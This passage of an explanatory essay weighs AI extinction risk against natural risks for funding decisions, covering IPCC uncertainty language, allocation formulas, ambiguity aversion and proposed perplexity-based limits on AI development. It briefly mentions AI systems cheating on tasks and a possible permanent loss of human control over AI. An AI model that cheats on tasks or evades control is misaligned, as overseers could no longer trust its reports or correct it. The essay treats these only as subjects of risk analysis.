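| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Ord's natural total, 0.01%; superforecasters on AI, 0.38% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts on AI, 3%; Ord on AI, 10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Khan on AI, 15% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Harvard audience on AI before the talk, 50% |
| Likely | 66–100% | The same audience afterwards, 70% |

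The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability.

The chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity this century is at most about 0.7%, even by the most cautious limit from the survival record, so the right IPCC term is "exceptionally unlikely". The evidence is strong and few people dispute that limit, so IPCC authors could probably make this judgement with high confidence.

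The evidence that AI will cause human extinction is limited, and agreement is low. In such cases, the rules call for those two descriptions without a likelihood. Authors may not use "about as likely as not", because Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve that phrase for a probability of 33% to 66% and forbid its use for a lack of knowledge. An IPCC-style report could therefore give a number for natural extinction risk but not for AI risk, so readers could not calculate the ratio between them.

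Such a report would represent the evidence more accurately than a bare ratio, but it would be less useful to the official choosing between two programmes. "Limited evidence, low agreement" could describe a dispute over whether a risk is 10% or 1%, or one over whether it is 10% or one in a billion. The guidance partly makes up for this by instructing authors to rate each step of a causal chain separately. For example, they could report robust evidence that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, but limited evidence about what far more capable systems would do.

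The likelihood scale is also too coarse for extinction. Its lowest term covers everything from zero to 1%, so the same term applies to Ord's total for natural risks and to the superforecasters' estimate for AI, which is 38 times as large.

The IPCC has also had trouble expressing probabilities in words. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes one summary for policymakers for using the terms without printing the numbers, even though research shows that readers translate such words into widely different probabilities. *Confident, likely, or both?* mentions criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

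A report can also leave out the overall probability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace the ways AI might lead to extinction, collapse or a permanent loss of human control, and ask at each stage which safeguard would have to fail. They decline to estimate the chance of extinction, and point out that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. This approach is useful for finding weak safeguards, but someone who can afford to strengthen only one still has to judge which failure matters most.

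### Three parts of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in their 2017 article that a single confidence rating mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with more study. They call the last of these *responsiveness*.

The quality of evidence does not always match how much people agree or how certain they are. Climate scientists may have reliable evidence from careful simulations but still disagree because they use different models. A doctor who knows only that a disease is rare may be almost certain that an untested patient doesn't have it.

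Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision makers care about the distinction by giving 223 national security officials short descriptions of risky decisions. One described a raid to free five hostages, with either a 60% or a 75% chance that they were in the building. The descriptions also varied in whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation might change their view. Each of these three factors affected how officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, with no special training, could also tell the three apart. Judging a written scenario is very different from deciding on a real raid, but the results suggest that policymakers can use more information than a probability alone.

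Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of the three parts, the evidence and the range of opinion. They don't discuss the third, responsiveness, which matters most for timing. Obama at first sent analysts back for more evidence about Abbottabad. By the following spring they had run out of ways to get it, and the risk that bin Laden would leave kept growing, so there was little point in waiting. In the Syrian case, more study was possible and the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk.

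Four months of argument about AI risk in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, so another round of debate is a weak reason for delay. Tests of new AI systems might change more, and if so, there is a case for waiting for the results before making a costly decision. Whether there is time to wait depends on how fast AI advances, which is also a matter of judgement.

### Official assessments

Governments have mostly avoided putting the probabilities of natural and AI catastrophes side by side. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in response to an American law. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND could draw on astronomical and geological records for asteroids and eruptions, but it discussed AI mainly as something that might worsen other dangers or weaken people's control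 over decisions.

Britain's *National Risk Register* gives numerical likelihoods, but for emergencies much smaller than extinction. The 2025 edition puts each risk into one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and places a pandemic in the band from 5% to 25% over five years. It treats AI in general as a long-term, "chronic" risk and leaves it off the chart that plots likelihood against impact.

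The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI and gives no probability of its own. This is close to what the IPCC calls "limited evidence, low agreement".

These choices are defensible, since an official estimate of AI risk would look far more reliable than it is. But the same governments set budgets for AI safety, pandemic defence and asteroid tracking, and readers of the three documents can't tell what view of the relative risks those budgets are based on.

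### Better methods and what they cost

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. They then informally rated ten methods, five of which are shown in the table.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
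| Simple models and extrapolation from past data | Low | Low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured group judgement | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |

Beard and colleagues group the survival bound with simple extrapolation, which they rate as no more rigorous than one person's opinion. This seems too harsh for an upper limit, which needs fewer assumptions than a best guess. But they had good reason to distrust extrapolation in general. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million, a wider gap than that between the AI experts' 3% and the public's 1 in 30 million.

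The review favours structured group judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. It also recommends the IPCC's practice of rating likelihood and confidence separately. Beard and colleagues think researchers often hide their uncertainty and reasoning to protect their reputations, although stating both would take little extra work.

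Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the easier of the ten methods to use generally give poorer results. Better estimates will therefore usually take more work. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but argued that the field could easily improve on both counts, because so many researchers use even the simple methods badly.

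The 2022 tournament later took far more effort than a survey, but it still did not bring the AI estimates together.

Baum also argued that only some decisions require the probability of a catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decision. A laboratory can choose between two air filters at the same price by finding out which one leaks less, without estimating the chance of a pandemic. The official in the opening example, who is choosing between asteroids and AI, does need the probabilities, but also needs to know how much each programme would lower the risk.

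Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is harder for AI. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce that risk. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems reliable and controllable in order to sell them. The official would have to separate the programme's effect from work that would have happened anyway, so the cut of a hundredth may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

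## Whether the comparison can still guide decisions

An official choosing between an asteroid programme and an AI programme needs to know only which would lower the risk of extinction more, not whether AI is a hundred or a hundred thousand times as dangerous as natural hazards. People who accept that the risk ratio is unreliable can still defend the comparison, because a decision may depend only on which risk is larger or whether a risk exceeds some threshold. Either can be judged correctly even when the ratio is badly wrong.

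### The estimate at which the choice flips

Suppose the same effort removes the same share of either risk, say a tenth. A tenth of a larger risk is more than a tenth of a smaller one, so technological risk comes first whenever it is the more probable of the two. Now suppose the effort is ten times less effective against technological risk and removes only a hundredth of it. Technological risk then comes first only if it is more than ten times as probable as natural risk. In general, if the same effort removes k times as large a share of the natural risk N as of the technological risk T, technological risk comes first when

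T > k × N

In the earlier choice between asteroids and AI, the asteroid programme halved its risk and the AI programme cut its risk by 1%, so k was 50. Multiplying 50 by Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for asteroids gives the threshold of 1 in 20,000 for AI.

The table sets N to each of the three limits from the survival record, converted to the period up to 2100. Each entry is the estimate of technological extinction risk at which the choice reverses.

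| Limit on natural extinction risk | Equally effective | Ten times less effective against technological risk | 100 times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain limit for our species | 0.54% | 5.4% | 54% |
| Probable limit for our species | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Probable limit for the genus | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

In the row for the probable limit on our species, Ord's 10% for AI is above all three figures, though his estimate also counts catastrophes that leave survivors and covers the period to 2120. The AI experts' 3% and the biorisk experts' 1% for engineered pathogens are high enough if work on technological risk is ten times less effective, but not if it is 100 times less effective. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is high enough only if work on AI is at most about four times less effective. Their 0.01% for engineered pathogens and the public's 1 in 30 million for AI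 are too low in every column.

Because these are upper limits on natural risk, an estimate that passes would also pass against the true risk, and one that fails might still pass against it. The superforecasters put natural extinction risk, including disease, at about 0.0061%. At that level, work on AI could be 62 times less effective than work on natural risks and still come first, while work on engineered pathogens could be at most 1.6 times less effective.

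Those two numbers are risk ratios, since dividing T by N gives the value of k at which the choice changes. An error in the ratio therefore matters only if it moves the ratio to the other side of k. Errors of a factor of ten in both of Ord's totals could cut the ratio to 17. Technological risk would still take priority if k were 10, but not if k were 50. Nobody has measured k. Knowing which risk is larger is enough to make the choice only if one thinks work on technological risk is at least as effective as work on natural risk.

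Dividing a whole budget can take more information than deciding where the next pound should go, because early spending on a problem usually achieves more than later spending. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same share of it, whichever risk it is. The best division is then in proportion to the risks, as in Ord's Principle of Proportionality, so it depends on the ratio of technological to natural risk. At a ratio of 1,700, natural risk should get 0.06% of the money, and at a ratio of 17 it should get 5.6%. The budget for natural risk therefore differs almost a hundredfold between the two ratios, while the share for technological risk only moves between 94.4% and 99.94%.

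### Multiplying the chances of survival

Humanity has to survive every risk, so if the risks are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate ones. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget so as to make that product as large as possible. For two risks, it is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂)

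Here s is the chance of surviving a risk without new spending, v is the amount spent on it, and a is how much each unit of spending raises the chance of survival, called the risk's *addressability*. Spending one unit on a risk multiplies the whole product by 1 + a/s, so the next unit should go wherever s/a is lowest. Spending on that risk gradually raises its s/a, and once this equals another risk's, further money should be split between them.

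This rule can produce surprising results when survival is unlikely. Suppose people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% of 80%).

Most published estimates imply much better odds. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. When every chance of survival is close to 1, dividing by it changes little, so the decision depends mainly on how much risk the money removes. The size of a risk then matters mainly because it limits how much can be removed.

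Ord's figures give a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99.99% chance of surviving natural hazards. Cutting AI risk by a hundredth of its value raises the overall chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Removing natural risk completely, the most that spending on it could achieve, raises it by only 0.009 points. If the whole budget could either make that cut in AI risk or halve natural risk, s/a would be 900 budgets for AI and about 20,000 for natural risk. With two risks, splitting the money is better only when these figures differ by less than one budget, so all of it should go to AI.

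The chance of surviving AI affects the comparison more for someone who is very worried about it. After the talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate implied only a 30% chance of survival. For someone with that view, removing one percentage point of AI risk is worth over three times as much as removing one point of natural risk, because even if humanity were saved from an asteroid, it would still have a 70% chance of being wiped out by AI.

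Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money this way. They asked 2,072 Americans, recruited online, to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three unnamed disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would help. They spread their spending too evenly. In the first experiment, their answers averaged 1.03 on a measure of spread, compared with 0.83 for the best answers and 1.10 for an equal three-way split.

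Participants favoured risks that money could reduce more, but they responded much less to the chances of survival, giving them about a quarter of the weight that the best answers required. Describing the spending as raising the chance of survival, instead of lowering the chance of disaster, hardly changed their choices. One group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is the information needed to apply the rule. This group did no better, and 59% of its members failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

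The survival chances in these tasks could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. If someone were choosing between natural and AI risk at Ord's figures, ignoring the chances of survival would do little harm, but spreading money evenly could waste a lot of it. The participants were members of the public, and spreading money is often sensible in real life, where returns diminish, but Elga and colleagues had told them that returns were constant. The researchers suggest preventing the mistake by showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated effect on overall risk. The label on a budget that covers AI would be as uncertain as the AI estimate behind it.

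### Allowing for unequal evidence

None of these calculations depends on how good the evidence is. If the official wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, a poorly supported estimate of 0.38% counts as much as a well-supported one. Many people think the two should count differently, and economists have developed decision rules that allow for this.

The discussion usually starts with Ellsberg's urn problem. *Ambiguity preferences for health* describes a version in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Ellsberg expected people to prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour won.

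In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this preference. A person judges each option by its worst expected result across a range of probabilities. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50.

Such a rule may favour natural hazards because the evidence about them is better, but this depends on what is uncertain. In the table, natural risk is 0.01% and the natural programme always halves it. The percentages show the highest overall risk that could remain under each choice.

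| What is uncertain | Fund the natural programme | Fund the AI programme | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger: AI risk is between 0.001% and 3%, and the AI programme halves it | 3.005% | 1.51% | AI |
| The remedy: AI risk is 1%, and the AI programme removes between none and a tenth of it | 1.005% | 1.01% | Natural |

In both cases, the worst-case rule can reverse a choice based on expected risk. If the official's average estimate of the uncertain danger is 0.005%, the natural programme removes twice as much expected risk, but an official following the rule still chooses the AI programme. When the remedy is uncertain, an AI programme that removes a twentieth of the risk on average would do ten times as much good as the natural one, but the official rejects it because it might do nothing.

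Doctors face a similar problem. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) showed that a doctor who dislikes unknown odds becomes more willing to treat when the diagnosis is uncertain, but less willing when the treatment's effects are uncertain. Treating a patient who may be ill protects against the worst outcome, whereas an unproven treatment may itself cause harm.

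With AI, both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the programme are uncertain. If the risk could be as high as 3% but the programme might be useless, the worst cases are 3.01% with the AI programme and 3.005% with the natural one, so an official following the rule would choose the natural programme. To choose the AI programme instead, the official would need to be sure that it removes at least 1/600 of the AI risk.

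The rule also gives whoever chooses the range a lot of influence over the decision. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and an official who accepted that range would judge the two programmes as if the danger were 70%. Extreme estimates are often the least well supported, so relying on them is a strange response to poor evidence. A compromise could give some weight to the worst case and some to the average, but someone would have to choose the weights.

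### When to gather more evidence first

An official who is unsure can also pay for research before choosing. Suppose the natural programme removes 50 in a million of extinction risk, and the AI programme removes a hundredth of whatever the AI risk is. The AI programme is then the better choice only if the AI risk is above 0.5%. The official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 3%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. The AI programme would remove either 300 in a million or 1 in a million, which averages to about 31, so without more evidence the official should choose the natural programme.

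If a study could reveal the true figure first, the official would choose the AI programme in the one case in ten where it is better, and the natural programme otherwise. The expected reduction would be

0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 50 = 75 in a million

The study is therefore worth 25 in a million, half as much as the natural programme. But if the official were sure that AI risk was above 0.5%, a study to find out whether it was 3% or 10% would be worth nothing for this choice.

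This favours research into questions whose answers could move an estimate across the flip point. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. That crosses the flip point in this example, so good evidence about when AGI will arrive could change their choice.

A real study would be less reliable than this imaginary one and would take time, during which the danger might grow. Whether to study first also depends on what would happen otherwise. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* shows that for a doctor who dislikes unknown odds, uncertainty about the diagnosis makes testing more attractive if the patient would otherwise go untreated, and less attractive if the patient would otherwise be treated. By analogy, uncertainty about AI risk is a good reason to fund research if a government would otherwise do nothing, but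 a weaker reason to wait for the results if it is ready to act.

### When action might make things worse

The threshold calculation assumes that work on AI risk lowers that risk, even if only slightly. Some critics doubt that anyone can know this. Research that makes AI systems easier to control could also make them easier to sell, which could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Restrictions on careful companies could help careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, while many supporters of restrictions think the opposite.

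Suppose a programme cuts AI risk by 1% if it works and raises it by 1% if it backfires. If there is a 60% chance that it works, the expected cut is 0.2%, a fifth as much as from a programme that is certain to work, so the AI risk needed to justify it is five times higher. At 55%, the AI risk needed is ten times higher. At 50%, the expected cut is zero, and even an enormous risk ratio can't justify the programme. Below 50%, a higher AI risk makes the programme look worse. This objection is therefore more damaging than doubts about the size of the risk.

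Doing nothing also has unknown effects, but a more useful reply for anyone deciding what to do is that some actions are much less likely to backfire than others. Measuring how often AI models cheat, or requiring companies to report accidents, seems less likely to increase the danger than a ban that might move development to another country. Work on natural hazards isn't completely safe either, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. So the objection is a reason to compare particular programmes, not to ignore AI risk altogether. It also means that "AI is the greater risk" is not by itself an argument for any particular AI policy.

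### Small guesses and enormous losses

Another objection is that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny made-up probability of it can outweigh every other consideration. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the victim trusts the promise, the stranger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

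A choice between two extinction risks partly avoids this problem. Extinction is equally bad whether an asteroid or AI causes it, so comparing the two risks doesn't require an estimate of how large the loss would be. A government choosing between AI safety and hospitals would still need one.

Even when both risks are of extinction, though, natural risk is so low that a guess can easily exceed it. Someone who invents a new danger and cautiously gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 has put it at ten times Ord's total for natural risk. People also find it hard to guess small enough numbers, as titotal's imagined friend did when asked about Yellowstone. Comparison with natural risk is therefore a poor test of whether a danger with a guessed probability deserves attention.

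Price replies that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He thinks the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms work this way, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

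The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million, although it isn't clear what period or event should correspond to a single flight. Even Ord's total for natural risk over a century is 1,000 times higher. But the public's 1 in 30 million is lower, so Price's reply works only for people who already trust the higher estimates. Price's low threshold is also a better argument for investigating a danger than for spending any particular amount on it.

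A rule of ignoring probabilities below some cutoff would give different results depending on the time period used. A cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would exclude a natural risk of 1 in a million per year, but not the same risk stated as 1 in 10,000 per century.

Enormous gains can dominate a calculation as easily as enormous losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and might either make everyone extremely rich or wipe out humanity. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies spending a lot on safety, and that if the risk can't be removed completely, it may be better not to build such AI.

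This result depends on how much people value growing richer without end. If people's well-being can rise without limit, the possible gains can outweigh the risk of extinction, and going ahead with the technology may be worthwhile. Even then, Growiec and Prettner found that a society acting in its members' interests would pay a lot to reduce the risk. Spending on safety is therefore easier to defend than stopping, because it depends less on how one values a very rich future.

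### A limit based on a measurement

A safety rule can use a measurable quantity instead of an extinction probability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use *perplexity* to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity.

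According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

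Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in early December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which models are rewarded for doing tasks well, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

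There is good evidence that perplexity misses much of the difference in capability between models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the improvement coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds that, among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity grew 52% as fast as those of the best models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

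The cap could also backfire. Lorica points out that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. A company might then obey the limit while building systems that are harder to control.

Perplexity, like the length of human survival, can be measured, but it measures a model's capability and gives no direct evidence of how likely that model is to cause a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, and warn that neither has an agreed scale. Perplexity could provide a rough scale for capability, but companies would still need a way to judge whether their ability to monitor AI had improved enough.

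Such a rule is useful because people can agree to it without agreeing on the risk. Someone who puts extinction risk from AI at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% might accept the same limit. Someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million would probably think the delay was not worth it, unless they were worried about smaller disasters. Companies can apply the limit without an extinction probability, but whoever decides how strict to make it still has to judge how much danger would justify the delay.
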